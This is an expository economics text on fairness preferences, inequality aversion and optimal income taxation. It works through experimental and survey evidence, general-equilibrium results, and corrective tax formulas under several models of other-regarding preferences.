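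In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) studied such views among more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant acted as a spectator who decided how to divide $6 between two real workers, one of whom had initially received all of it. Some spectators learned that the richer worker had won a lottery, and others that the richer worker had been more productive. For a third group, the money had also come from a lottery, but for every $2 they took from the richer worker, the poorer one got only $1.

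The researchers measured the inequality that spectators left with a Gini index, which runs from 0 for an equal division to 1 when one worker has everything. *The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) reports an average of 0.366 when the cause was luck and 0.678 when it was merit. This is equivalent to splitting the $6 into about $4.10 and $1.90 after luck, and about $5.03 and $0.97 after merit. *Merit or luck?* (Mercer, 2026) reports that making redistribution costly raised the inequality people accepted by only 14 per cent.

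Optimal income tax models account for the cost of redistribution but usually don't distinguish between merit and luck. Lockwood and Weinzierl's planner makes a related distinction by compensating people for low ability but not for their tastes, though many people would also count high ability as merit.

Rutar reports that about 37 per cent of people worldwide are meritocrats, who accept inequality due to performance but not luck, about 37 per cent are libertarians, who accept both, and about 27 per cent are egalitarians, who accept neither. Views differed widely between countries. Canada had the largest share of meritocrats, at 70 per cent, and China the largest share of libertarians, at 71 per cent. Each spectator saw only one situation, so researchers estimated these shares for whole populations. They calculated the share of meritocrats by subtracting the share of spectators who accepted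 inequality due to luck from the share who accepted it due to performance.

The Chinese result may instead reflect reluctance to make an active choice, because a spectator who does nothing leaves all $6 with one worker and so looks like a libertarian. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-meritocrats or choice-reluctant meritocrats?*, ran a redistribution experiment in China and France to examine whether Chinese participants reject meritocracy or are just reluctant to choose.

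Spectators also give up nothing themselves, so even selfish people can express a view about fairness. In a study that Fehr and Charness describe, participants who were selfish in ordinary division games ignored who had earned the money when their own payoff was at stake. By contrast, 70 per cent of altruists and 60 per cent of inequality-averse participants showed some concern for merit. Spectator experiments can therefore exaggerate how much people would sacrifice for their ideals.

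People's attitudes to redistribution also depend on their factual beliefs. Two meritocrats may disagree about a tax because one thinks that high earners worked hard and the other thinks they were lucky. A planner who wanted to respect their preferences would need to find out which of them was right, and could not do so by counting votes for the tax. Judgements of merit can also rest on incomplete thinking. In several experiments, most people rewarded performance without allowing for unequal opportunities, even when they had credible information that the disadvantaged worker would have done much better with equal opportunities. Roemer's method makes that allowance by comparing people only with others from the same background, so it may differ from what much of the public considers fair.

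### Asking the public how much equality is worth

Laboratory weights are hard to use in a decision about a cancer screening programme, so health economists often ask the public directly. In England, people in the poorest fifth of society can expect about 62 years in full health, and those in the richest fifth about 74. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) asked people to choose seven times between two imaginary programmes. Programme A always gave seven more years to the rich and three to the poor. Programme B gave three more years to the rich, and its gain to the poor started at eight years and shrank with each choice. The researchers noted where people switched to A.

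They turned these answers into a number $\varepsilon$ from the Atkinson index, a standard measure of inequality. An extra year for a poor person then counts this many times as much as an extra year for a rich person:

$$\left(\frac{H_{\text{rich}}}{H_{\text{poor}}}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

where $H$ is expected years in full health. The median respondent had an $\varepsilon$ of 10.95, which gives a weight of $(74/62)^{10.95}$, or about seven. About 82 per cent of the 244 respondents would give up some total health to reduce inequality.

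Robson and colleagues applied this to two ways of reminding people to attend bowel cancer screening. Reminding everyone would gain 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people, and reminders aimed at the poorest would gain 3,850. Once the calculation allows for inequality, the targeted reminders rank higher if $\varepsilon$ is above 8.

But the weight of seven is imprecise. The median respondent preferred B when it gave the poor four years and A when it gave them three, and the researchers treated the midpoint, three and a half years, as the point of indifference. If the true point was close to four years, $\varepsilon$ would be about 7.4 and the weight just under four, which would favour reminding everyone. If it was close to three, the weight could be arbitrarily large. An earlier English study that used face-to-face interviews and no explanatory video found an $\varepsilon$ of 28.9, which would imply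 a weight of more than 160 for the same gap in health.

Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, used a similar questionnaire and also found a median weight of six to seven. However, only 440 of their 965 respondents gave consistent answers. Of those, 132 chose A every time and 154 chose B every time, so nearly two-thirds never switched. Those who always chose B preferred, in the last question, a programme that gives both rich and poor fewer extra years than A does. Some people may value equality that much, and *E‐learning and health inequality aversion* notes that standard questionnaires often produce extreme egalitarian answers. But anyone who picked the same letter throughout without thinking would also count as consistent.

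Surveys about well-being have similar problems. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 people in Britain how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The median respondent thought raising it from 9 to 10 was worth about half as much as raising it from 2 to 3. In the same kind of formula, with life satisfaction in place of health, this gives an inequality aversion of 0.48. But 21 per cent of respondents said the questions made no sense at all. Inequality aversion was about −0.1 in that group and 0.61 among those who said the questions made complete sense.

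Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 people in Britain to evaluate gambles over life satisfaction, and found much stronger inequality aversion than Layard and Oparina did. If raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 is worth 100, Cooper and colleagues' evidence implies that raising someone's from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 13, depending on how one combines the answers. Layard and Oparina's evidence implies that it is worth more than 50.

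Studies that ask about transfers from richer to poorer people usually find an aversion to income inequality between 0.1 and 0.5, while studies that ask people to choose between imaginary societies find values from 1 to over 3. An extra pound for someone on £20,000 counts twice as much as one for someone on £80,000 if the value is 0.5, and 64 times as much if it is 3. Paying people for their answers may not change the results much, since *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) found that high stakes made no significant difference to the fairness preferences it measured.

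These surveys partly answer Manski's objection that researchers choose the curvature of the social welfare function themselves. But when respondents say which programme the government should choose, they are giving a view about how to combine people's interests. Their answers don't show how much their own utility falls when others are unequal, or how much income they would give up to prevent that inequality. A planner who used such a survey to give the poor a weight of seven, and also counted everyone's dislike of inequality as part of their utility, might count the same concern twice.

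## Why markets hide concern for others and policy should not ignore it

Most people in experiments care about others to some extent, but economists can usually explain what people buy without assuming that they do. Schmidt (2010) notes in *Social Preferences and Competition* that many economists presume other-regarding preferences don't matter in competitive markets. In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011) found that what a person buys is independent of what other people have if and only if that person's preferences are separable.

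### What purchases can reveal

With separable preferences, $f_j[v_j(z_j), z_{-j}]$, person $j$ ranks her own bundles by $v_j$, whatever other people have. Suppose Helen has £100 to spend on bread and wine, and her neighbour Owen loses his job. The news may make her miserable, but it doesn't change how she ranks the baskets she can afford, so she buys what she would have bought anyway.

The other half of the theorem is harder to prove. Suppose Helen's purchases never depend on what Owen has, at any prices and any income of hers. Heidhues and Riedel (2007) explain the idea in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*. At the basket Helen chooses, the amount of wine she would give up for another loaf matches the prices in the shop. If Owen's bad luck changed that amount, she would choose a different basket. By varying her income and the prices, an economist could check this for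 every basket she might buy. The economist can then use a theorem by Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa to derive a ranking of baskets from her purchases. This ranking is $v_j$, and it is the same whatever Owen has because her purchases are the same.

This half of the proof requires that Helen's purchases respond smoothly to prices and that she always wants more. If she never wanted more than two loaves and two bottles a week, Owen's situation might affect how she ranks larger baskets, but her purchases would not reveal this because she would never buy a larger basket.

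If everyone's preferences are separable, prices and purchases throughout the economy are the same as they would be if each person kept their own $v_j$ but had no feelings about anyone else. Dufwenberg and colleagues assume here that nobody is big enough to influence prices and that firms maximise profits. The second assumption is more questionable than usual, because if many small shareholders together own most of a company and envy its one large shareholder, they might vote for lower profits.

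Most models economists use to explain experiments are separable, provided that people compare their overall well-being and not particular possessions. The same person can therefore give away half her money in a laboratory dictator game and look selfish in a supermarket, because her choice makes a stranger richer only in the laboratory. She would shop differently only if she disliked being ahead so much that she would rather throw money away, which requires a weight $\beta$ above 1.

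Concern for status often isn't separable. If Owen's new car makes Helen want a better car instead of a holiday, her purchases depend on his, and an economist with good enough data could detect the dependence.

### Choosing under a policy and choosing the policy

Manski proves a similar result that also covers choices such as how long to work or which medical treatment to accept. A policy gives person $j$ a set of options, from which $j$ chooses $c_j$. Person $j$'s utility is

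$$u_j = f_j[v_j(c_j), P]$$

where $P$ describes how characteristics, options and choices are distributed across the population. Person $j$ may therefore care about how unequal incomes are, or about whether everyone has the same opportunities. Manski assumes that $f_j$ rises with $v_j$, and that the population is so large that $j$'s own choice makes no difference to $P$. According to his Proposition 1, $j$ then behaves as if self-centred, whatever $j$ thinks about the distribution.

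Under a given policy, $P$ is the same whichever option $j$ picks, and $f_j$ rises with $v_j$, so the option with the highest $v_j$ also gives the highest $u_j$.

A planner's choice is different because a new policy changes $P$. A surgeon who wants high earners to pay more tax may vote for an increase and still cut her hours when her own tax goes up. Economists can therefore still use their estimates of how taxes affect hours of work even if people care about each other, but they can't use them to work out how much the surgeon loses from the tax, or whether she loses at all.

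Manski admits that his conclusion conflicts with some seemingly altruistic behaviour, such as small gifts to large charities. A £10 gift to a famine appeal leaves the distribution of income practically unchanged and the donor £10 poorer. One explanation is warm glow, satisfaction from the act of giving, apart from what the gift achieves. In that case the gift belongs in $v_j$, alongside goods such as bread and wine, and the proposition still holds. Another is that the donor cares about each person she helps rather than the distribution as a whole. Feeding one family may matter just as much to her when a million others are hungry, so she doesn't see the gift's effect as negligible.

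### A tax that everyone wants and a gift that nobody makes

According to the first welfare theorem, competitive markets leave no Pareto improvement for a government to make. The usual proof assumes self-centred preferences. If people care about others but their preferences are separable, markets still leave no way to raise everyone's $v_j$, though there may be ways to raise everyone's utility. Dufwenberg and colleagues cite a proof by John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis that such inefficiency is the normal case.

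Suppose 1,000 rich people consume 90 each and 1,000 poor people consume 10 each. The poor care only about their own consumption. A rich person who consumes $c$ has the utility function

$$u = \ln c + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k} \ln c_k$$

where the sum runs over the poor. The rich therefore care about the average poor person half as much as about themselves.

| | What it costs a rich person | What it returns to that person |
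|---|---|---|
| One rich person gives 1 to a poor person | $\ln 90 - \ln 89 \approx 0.011$ | $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\ln 11 - \ln 10}{1000} \approx 0.00005$ |
| Every rich person pays a tax of 1, which goes equally to the poor | $\ln 90 - \ln 89 \approx 0.011$ | $\frac{1}{2} \times (\ln 11 - \ln 10) \approx 0.048$ |

A giver loses more than 200 times as much utility from a gift as she gains from it, so nobody gives. This holds even if the other 999 rich people have already given, because she would still lose 0.011 and achieve almost nothing. Under the tax, each rich person gains about 0.036 overall and each poor person gains about 0.095, a Pareto improvement that the market won't bring about. An economist who inferred the rich people's preferences from their shopping would find only $\ln c$, and would report that the tax makes them all worse off.

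The rich would support a much larger tax. Another unit of tax lowers a rich person's utility by $1/c_{rich}$ through their own consumption and raises it by $1/(2c_{poor})$ through their concern for the poor. The rich therefore gain until they have twice as much as the poor, which happens at a tax of about 23, when they have 67 each and the poor have 33. They would gain from a small tax with any weight above one-ninth, because an extra unit adds nine times as much to $\ln c$ at 10 as at 90.

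The example depends on the rich caring about the average poor person. If they put a weight of a half on every poor person separately, a single gift of 1 would be worth 0.048 to the giver. If nobody else gave, she would give away about 70 of her 90, which hardly anyone does. But the weight on each person could be very small. Waldmann (2007), in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution*, argues that "a little bit of altruism changes everything", because redistribution can be a Pareto improvement even if people put a weight of only 0.00001 on each stranger's well-being.

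With that weight on everyone else, rich and poor, the rich people in the example would still give nothing, but they would all gain from the tax once each group had about 13,000 people. Tiny weights add up across a large population, so with ten million people in each group, the same rich person would vote for almost equal incomes. If most rich people wouldn't vote that way, the weight they give each stranger must get smaller as the population grows, as it does when they care about an average.

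### Redistribution that givers also want

Harold Hochman and James Rodgers made this kind of argument for redistribution in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969). Economists who followed the public finance economist Richard Musgrave separated using resources efficiently from redistributing income. They treated redistribution as a matter of value judgement, with no benefit to the people who paid for it. Hochman and Rodgers imagined two men, Mutt and Jeff, with incomes of $10,000 and $3,000. If Mutt's utility rises enough when Jeff's income does, a transfer makes both of them better off. An economist can recommend it without comparing Mutt's utility with Jeff's.

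If Mutt and Jeff are the only two people, Mutt can give Jeff the money himself. But when there are millions of people like Mutt, each does better by leaving the giving to the others, and they may all prefer a law that makes everyone pay. Hochman and Rodgers compare this to agreeing to pay taxes for other public goods. Their reasoning doesn't require much sympathy for the poor. *Justifications for Redistribution* (2018), a critical survey, points out that transfers may relieve fear of the poor as well as pity for them.

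The argument fails unless everyone who pays the tax cares enough about the people it helps. Hochman and Rodgers assumed that everyone had the same tastes, that taxes didn't discourage work, and that nobody could hide what they wanted. They acknowledged that a real tax would also fall on some Mutts who don't care about Jeff, or who would rather he stayed poor. If just one of the 1,000 rich people in the example is selfish, the tax leaves him worse off by 0.011 and is no longer a Pareto improvement. Every broad sample that Fehr and Charness collected included some selfish people, so any national tax would leave many people worse off in this way.

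A government could exempt people who say they don't care about the poor, but then the altruists would have a reason to say the same. The altruists could also try to organise the giving without the government. If about 230 of the rich formed a club and gave 1 each, every member would gain, but each would gain more by leaving and letting the rest pay. So in practice, a government that taxes everyone still has to judge that the gains matter more than the selfish taxpayers' losses. But Hochman and Rodgers's argument shows that economists may be counting many willing taxpayers as losers.

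There is also little sign that concern for the poor explains how governments redistribute. Hochman and Rodgers compared their model with estimates of what American families gained or lost from all taxes and public spending in 1960. The poorest families gain most in the model, but in the estimates families with incomes under $2,000 gained $441 on average, while those with between $2,000 and $3,000 gained $1,110. These figures are rough because they depend on assumptions about how much each family benefited from things like national defence.

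Their colleague, the economist James Buchanan, at first argued for redistribution on even broader grounds. Kuehn (2022) recounts in *The Hardest of All the Problems* that by the mid-1970s Buchanan had largely rejected that approach and adopted narrower criteria.

### When a government can still rely on markets

A government may be able to help the poor without interfering with what people buy and sell. According to the second welfare theorem, markets can reach any Pareto-efficient state if the government first makes the right lump-sum transfers, which are payments that people can't change by behaving differently. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that this remains true when people care about each other's well-being, as long as extra resources can always be shared out in a way that makes everyone better off.

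Their proof starts with a wasteful state, one in which the government could raise everyone's $v_j$. The government could instead leave each $v_j$ unchanged and have resources left over. By assumption, it could share these out so that everyone's utility rises, so the wasteful state wasn't efficient. An efficient state therefore wastes nothing, and the ordinary theorem applies.

The condition fails only when people are extremely hostile. Suppose two people each have a utility equal to their own $v$ minus twice the other's. For both to gain from extra resources, each person's $v$ would have to rise by more than twice as much as the other's, which is impossible. If they start with nothing, any consumption makes at least one of them worse off, so it is Pareto efficient for both to consume nothing. No market will lead there, because each person spends whatever they have. If they instead subtracted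 half of the other's $v$, both would gain from an equal rise, so the theorem still holds with ordinary envy.

The bigger difficulty is practical. To take 23 from each rich person in the example and leave the rest to the market, the government would have to know who was rich regardless of what they chose to earn, and Mirrlees's planner doesn't know that.

Dufwenberg and colleagues also ask when markets are efficient without transfers. They consider people who care about what others can afford rather than what others buy, such as a childless man who wants every family to be able to pay for childcare, whether or not they use it. They hold prices fixed, because a price change alters what everyone can afford and might please an altruist by itself. At those prices, markets leave no Pareto improvement if every redistribution of income would make somebody worse off.

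This nearly restates the condition, but it also implies that if an improvement is possible at those prices, the government can make it by moving income between people, without telling anyone what to buy.

Whether the condition holds depends on how much more an extra pound is worth to the poor than to the rich. If utility in the example depended on consumption itself rather than its logarithm, a tax of 1 would cost each rich person 1 and return only a half. Any transfer to the poor would then hurt at least one rich person, and any transfer from the poor would hurt the poor. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that the condition also holds in large populations for versions of several standard models, including the Fehr-Schmidt model, but only if an extra pound is worth fairly similar amounts at different incomes.

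Incomes in most countries are too unequal for that to be a safe assumption. If the rich people in the example have Fehr-Schmidt preferences over $\ln c$, they gain from a small tax when their dislike of being ahead, $b$, is above 0.2. Nunnari and Pozzi's average is 0.34, though it may not carry over from laboratory games to incomes. If the two groups consumed 60 and 50 instead of 90 and 10, $b$ would have to be above 0.9. The condition is plausible for redistribution between people who are almost equally well off, but much less so between rich and poor. Dufwenberg and colleagues themselves think the condition is incompatible with much real charity.

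If 300 of the 1,000 rich people were selfish, a tax of 1 on each of the other 700 would still benefit those 700 and the poor, and would cost the selfish nothing. The market outcome is therefore inefficient, but the government could correct it without hurting anyone only if it could tell who was selfish.

### Investments, gardens and jobs

Some markets do reveal concern for others. Suppose Helen is choosing investments, and a boom and a slump are equally likely. She can choose any payouts for the boom and the slump that add up to £200. If she cared only about herself and got utility $\ln c$ from receiving £$c$, she would choose £100 in each. Owen's investments will pay him £150 in a boom and £50 in a slump. If Helen also loses utility equal to 0.4 times the amount by which Owen's $\ln c$ exceeds hers, she chooses about £117 in a boom and £83 in a slump. She partly copies his gamble to avoid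 falling too far behind him.

Once Helen knows whether there has been a boom, her preferences are separable, because she wants as much as possible whatever Owen has. But she has to choose beforehand, and how much an extra pound is worth to her in each case depends on what Owen will have in that case. Heidhues and Riedel prove that people whose feelings work like this generally don't behave as if they were selfish when the future is uncertain. An exception is when the economy as a whole has the same resources in good times and bad. Everyone who dislikes risk can then insure fully, so the gap between Helen and Owen is the same whatever happens, and she usually has no reason to act differently from a selfish person.

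Public goods are another exception. Suppose Helen and Owen share a garden. A selfish Helen stops spending on it when another £1 would give her only £1 of enjoyment. If Owen would get as much enjoyment from that £1 as she would, and she values his enjoyment half as much as her own, the £1 is worth £1.50 to her, so she keeps spending. A spiteful Helen would stop sooner than a selfish one. Heidhues and Riedel's formal model also has only two people. But in a city of a million, someone who cared about the average resident would spend hardly any more on a public park than a selfish person, for the same reason that the rich people in the tax example give nothing.

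Schmidt adds jobs to the list. A contract for a tonne of wheat can specify everything that matters to the buyer, but an employment contract can't specify how carefully a nurse listens to her patients. She can put in less effort if she thinks the hospital treats her unfairly, or more if she feels well treated, so her views about fairness affect what the hospital gets for its money. Schmidt concludes that economists can ignore other-regarding preferences when predicting market behaviour only if preferences are separable and contracts are complete.

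These exceptions don't give economists an easy way to measure how much people care about the distribution of income. Helen's investments might reflect envy, or just a belief that a boom is likely. The nurse's effort reveals what she thinks of her employer, not of inequality in general. Manski doubts that economists will learn much about such preferences from observed choices, and would rather ask people what they would choose in hypothetical situations. In a survey, economists could ask the rich people in the example whether they would accept a tax of 1 if everyone like them had to pay it too, a choice they never face as shoppers.

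## Income taxes when people care about others' incomes

Few people deciding whether to take on more work think about how the extra income will affect the national distribution, because one person's earnings hardly change it. But small effects on many people can add up. Suppose a consultant accepts a project that pays £10,000, and each of a million other people would pay a tenth of a penny to keep her from becoming £10,000 richer. Together they would pay £1,000, which she has no reason to consider. Under Pigou's rule for pollution, a 10 per cent tax on the extra earnings would make her take their feelings into account. If they would instead pay to see her better off, the same rule would give her a subsidy.

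When people care about others' incomes, one person's income affects other people's well-being. In an income tax model, this externality adds a corrective term to the optimal marginal tax rate, alongside the usual redistributive term. The size and sign of the corrective term depend on why people care about each other's incomes.

### Competing for status

If people care about status, anyone's extra consumption makes everyone else look poorer by comparison, so the corrective tax is positive for both rich and poor. In *Optimal Redistributive Taxation When Individual Welfare Depends upon Relative Income*, Boskin and Sheshinski (1978) started from James Duesenberry's hypothesis that utility depends on relative rather than absolute consumption. They studied a negative income tax, which pays people with low incomes instead of taxing them, for a utilitarian planner and for one who cares only about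 the worst-off.

Concern for status can justify a tax even where there is no inequality to reduce. Imagine a country of identical people, each with this utility function in pounds:

$$u = c + 0.5(c - \bar c) - \frac{y^2}{80{,}000}$$

Here $c$ is the person's consumption, $\bar c$ is average consumption, $y$ is earnings and the last term is the cost of effort. Without a tax, everyone earns £60,000 in the hope of getting ahead. Nobody gets ahead, because everyone works equally hard. Each person's utility is £15,000. If they all earned £40,000, each would have a utility of £20,000, because the reduction in effort would be worth more than the lost income.

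A tax of one-third, with the revenue shared equally, makes everyone choose to earn £40,000. The rate is one-third because a £1 fall in the average is worth 0.5 to each person, while £1 of their own consumption is worth 1.5. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2023), in *Optimal Taxation and Social Preferences*, note that several studies of this kind justify much higher marginal tax rates than conventional models do.

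### Subsidising low earners and taxing high earners

If people dislike inequality, an extra pound of income can harm or benefit others, depending on who earns it. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman interpret the Fehr-Schmidt weights, $a$ for being behind and $b$ for being ahead, as amounts of money. In a population of $n$, each person would pay $a/n$ pounds for one richer person to consume £1 less, and $b/n$ pounds for one poorer person to consume £1 more. If $a$ is 0.43 and $b$ is 0.34, the averages in Nunnari and Pozzi's review, an extra pound for the country's highest earner costs other people 43p in total, while an extra pound for the lowest earner is worth 34p to them.

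Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2020), in *Inequality Aversion, Externalities, and Pareto-Efficient Income taxation*, concentrated on the corrective tax, leaving aside the difficulty of redistributing when the planner can't see people's abilities. In the Fehr-Schmidt case, the formula in their 2023 draft implies a corrective rate of

$$T'(F) = 1 - \frac{a + b\,e^{a+b}}{a+b}\,e^{-(a+b)F}$$

for someone who is richer than a share $F$ of the population. With the average weights, this gives:

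| Share of people who are poorer | Corrective marginal tax rate |
|---|---|
| None (the lowest earner) | −51% |
| 25% | −25% |
| 50% | −3% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 90% | 24% |
| Everyone else (the highest earner) | 30% |

A negative rate is a subsidy, so the lowest earner keeps each extra pound and receives another 51p.

These rates differ from the 43p and 34p because the planner has already shared out consumption so that another pound does equal good whoever receives it, including its effects on other people. Another pound for the highest earner does 43p of harm to others, so it has to be worth about £1.43 to him. His tax rate is the harm as a share of that £1.43, which is 30 per cent. Another pound for the lowest earner is worth 34p to others and only about 66p to him, so his rate is 34p as a share of 66p, or just over half.

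The formula contains a person's rank but not their income. A country where the richest person earns twice as much as the poorest would therefore have the same corrective rates as one where the richest earns a thousand times as much. It is hard to believe that people care so little about the size of income gaps. The result comes from assuming that each extra pound of a gap bothers people as much as the one before.

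In the Bolton-Ockenfels model, people compare their incomes only with the average. An extra pound for anyone raises the average by the same amount, so everyone faces the same corrective tax rate. People below the average dislike the rise, and people above it welcome it because it brings the average closer to them. In one version of the model, the rate is $\theta(2s-1)$, where $s$ is the share of people below the average and $\theta$ measures how much people mind their distance from it. The rate is only 6 per cent when $\theta$ is 0.3 and 60 per cent of people are below the average, and it is zero whenever half are below.

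The Fehr-Schmidt and Bolton-Ockenfels models both explain why people share money in a two-person game, but they imply different marginal tax rates for almost everyone. In their 2020 simulations using American disposable incomes, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman found large negative marginal rates for low earners and large positive ones for high earners with Fehr-Schmidt preferences. With Bolton-Ockenfels preferences, the rates were close to zero for everyone.

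### Adding redistribution

The 2023 draft puts these preferences into Mirrlees's model. The best marginal rate at each income satisfies

$$\frac{T'}{1-T'} = A \times B \times C + X$$

The first part is the economist Peter Diamond's form of the usual redistributive term. $A$ is larger when people's work responds less to tax. $B$ measures how much the planner gains by moving money away from people above this income, and $C$ is larger when more people earn above it. $X$ is the corrective term, written as a ratio of tax to take-home pay. Concern for others also changes $B$. If a rich man's consumption hurts other people, taking a pound from him helps them as well as whoever receives the pound.

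This overturns the well-known conclusion, reached by Efraim Sadka in 1976 and Jesus Seade in 1977, that the highest earner should face a marginal rate of zero. Suppose the best-paid banker in the country earns £5 million and faces a marginal rate of 40 per cent. On their reasoning, if the government stopped taxing income above £5 million, she might earn more and would pay as much tax as before, so nobody would lose. But if other people mind her getting richer, they do lose. The corrective term is therefore not zero at her income, although the redistributive term still is, since nobody earns more than she does.

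For a presentation of the research in *Optimal Taxation and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2023) took weights from the two ends of Nunnari and Pozzi's 95 per cent confidence intervals. The low estimates are 0.302 for $a$ and 0.266 for $b$, and the high ones are 0.642 and 0.396. For the highest earner, they report about 26 per cent at the low estimates and 46 per cent at the high ones. These figures appear to be values of $X$ rather than tax rates, in which case the rates would be about 21 and 32 per cent. The formula in their draft gives 23 and 40 per cent with the same weights. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but all are well above zero.

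Only one person has the highest income, so the rate on high earners in general matters more. In a simple version of the model, where unearned income doesn't affect how much people work and the planner gives no weight to the richest people's own utility, the rate on very high incomes satisfies

$$1 - T' = (1 - T_0)(1 - T_c)$$

where $T_0$ is the rate without other-regarding preferences and $T_c$ is the corrective rate. Suppose the elasticity of work with respect to pay is one-third and high abilities follow a Pareto distribution with a parameter of 2.4, as in Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman's simulations. $T_0$ is then 62.5 per cent. Corrective rates of 23 and 40 per cent raise it to about 71 and 77 per cent. The corrective tax takes a share of the 37.5p that a high earner would otherwise keep, so it adds fewer percentage points where the tax is already high.

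In the revised version of their paper, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2024) conclude that other-regarding preferences can substantially raise income tax rates, including top rates, and increase overall redistribution.

### Disliking inequality without comparing oneself

People may dislike living in an unequal country without comparing anyone's income with their own. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman consider two such cases. In one, people want a low Gini index. In the other, based on Charness and Rabin's work, people want the lowest income in society to be as high as possible.

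An extra pound raises the Gini index, $G$, only if the person who gets it is richer than a share $(1+G)/2$ of the population. If $G$ is 0.4, the threshold is 70 per cent, so the corrective term subsidises the bottom 70 per cent and taxes the top 30 per cent. The threshold is above 50 per cent because the index measures income gaps relative to average income, which an extra pound also raises. As in the Fehr-Schmidt model, the corrective rate rises with a person's rank.

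The Gini index responds little to how rich the rich are. When the index is 0.4, an extra pound for someone at the 99.99th percentile raises it by only about 3 per cent more than an extra pound for someone at the 99th, even if the first person consumes a thousand times as much. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman call this property somewhat unattractive. People who worry mainly about billionaires would need a different measure.

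If people care only about the lowest income and the poorest don't work, there is no corrective term. A lawyer who earns an extra £1,000 affects the consumption of someone without a job only through the tax she pays, which the redistributive term already covers. The highest earner's marginal rate returns to zero. Tax rates still tend to be higher than in the standard model, because everyone benefits when the planner raises money for the poorest. If the poorest do work, the planner should lower their marginal rate, since everyone is pleased when they earn more.

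### Crime, distrust and stolen bicycles

A person who cares only about himself could still want less inequality. If inequality increases crime and a thief takes his bicycle, he is worse off because of the income distribution, even if he never thinks about it. In *Inequality as an Externality*, Støstad (2023) builds on this argument in a chapter written with Frank Cowell. Other possible harms include distrust, social unrest and political polarisation. Inequality might also have benefits, such as encouraging innovation.

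Støstad and Cowell add a Gini term to each person's utility in Mirrlees's model. The size of the harm from inequality is $\eta$, the number of pounds a person would pay to lower the product of the Gini index and average income by £1. They take a range of values for $\eta$ from a 2005 survey by Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues, in which Swedish students chose between imaginary societies for their grandchildren. The median student had an $\eta$ of about 1, and about 7 per cent preferred more inequality.

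| $\eta$ | Change in income that would compensate someone on an average income for moving from Danish to American inequality | Best top marginal tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (inequality is beneficial) | 6% less | 26% |
| 0 | None | 63% |
| 1 | 13% more | 81% |
| 2 | 25% more | 88% |

These rates follow the same pattern as those for high earners with Fehr-Schmidt preferences. The standard model leaves a top earner with 37p of each extra pound, and the externality divides this by $1+\eta$. She keeps about half as much when $\eta$ is 1, and twice as much when it is −0.5. The top rates are the same for a utilitarian planner as for one who cares only about the worst-off. A government that cares only about the worst-off could therefore choose a top rate of 26 per cent if it believed inequality was good for society. If the harm comes mainly from the very highest incomes, the best top rate can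 exceed 95 per cent.

Top tax rates are especially sensitive to $\eta$ because, at the top, both the tax and people's response to it reduce inequality. When people work less because of a tax, the government loses revenue whatever they earn. But inequality falls when a surgeon on £300,000 cuts her hours, whereas it rises when a cleaner on £12,000 cuts his.

Støstad and Cowell also asked what values would make the American tax system of 2019 the best one. If lawmakers thought that inequality did no harm, the system would be consistent with a view that a dollar is generally worth more to the poor than to the rich. If they believed that $\eta$ was 1, it would make sense only if they valued one dollar for the richest as much as five for the poorest. This suggests that the system can't reflect both a preference for helping the poor and serious concern about the effects of inequality. It doesn't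 prove that lawmakers favour the rich, since they may never have tried to design the best tax.

The weak point is the evidence for $\eta$. More unequal countries have more homicides and less trust, but nobody can vary a whole country's inequality in an experiment to test whether it is the cause. Even if the entire correlation with homicide were causal, it would account for an $\eta$ of only about 0.07. In surveys that Støstad conducted in the United States with the economist Max Lobeck, 76 per cent of respondents believed that inequality increases crime and 68 per cent that it reduces trust, but these surveys measure beliefs about the effects rather than the effects themselves. The Swedish students may also have been thinking about more than crime. A student who chose an equal society out of sympathy for the poor, or to spare a grandchild from envy, would have the same $\eta$ as one who feared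 crime.

If Støstad and Cowell are right about the harm from inequality, that harm also affects the case for other taxes. Støstad points out in *The power of treating inequality as an externality* that the Atkinson-Stiglitz theorem assumes there are no externalities. If large fortunes damage democratic government, a tax on savings might be worthwhile even when everyone has the same tastes.

### From laboratory weights to national taxes

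Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman acknowledge that it is "far from straightforward" to generalise from experiments to society. A woman who would pay 40p to stop a stranger in a laboratory from getting £1 more than she does may never think about the incomes of people she will not meet. She may also accept that a high earner deserves more, as many of the spectators in Almås and colleagues' study did. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman's low and high estimates allow for statistical error in the average weights, but not for the possibility that people use quite different weights outside the laboratory.

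Even within the laboratory, the choice of evidence matters a great deal. Applying the same corrective formula to different sets of weights gives:

| Source of the weights | $a$ (behind) | $b$ (ahead) | Lowest earner | Highest earner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator games | 0.27 | 0.39 | −55% | 20% |
| Strategic games | 0.73 | 0.21 | −35% | 47% |
| *Inferring Hidden Motives* | 0.015 | 0.26 | −30% | 1% |

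The subsidy for low earners is large in every row, but the tax on the highest earner is almost zero in the last. Strategic games give the highest tax, but part of it may come from annoyance with an opponent, and there is no such opponent in the national income distribution.

*Envy, Inequity Aversion, and Optimal Income Taxation* (Choi 2009) shows that the effect of inequity aversion on the best tax also depends on whether people compare wages or wages minus the burden of effort. A porter might resent a colleague who earns twice as much, but not after learning that the colleague works every night and most weekends.

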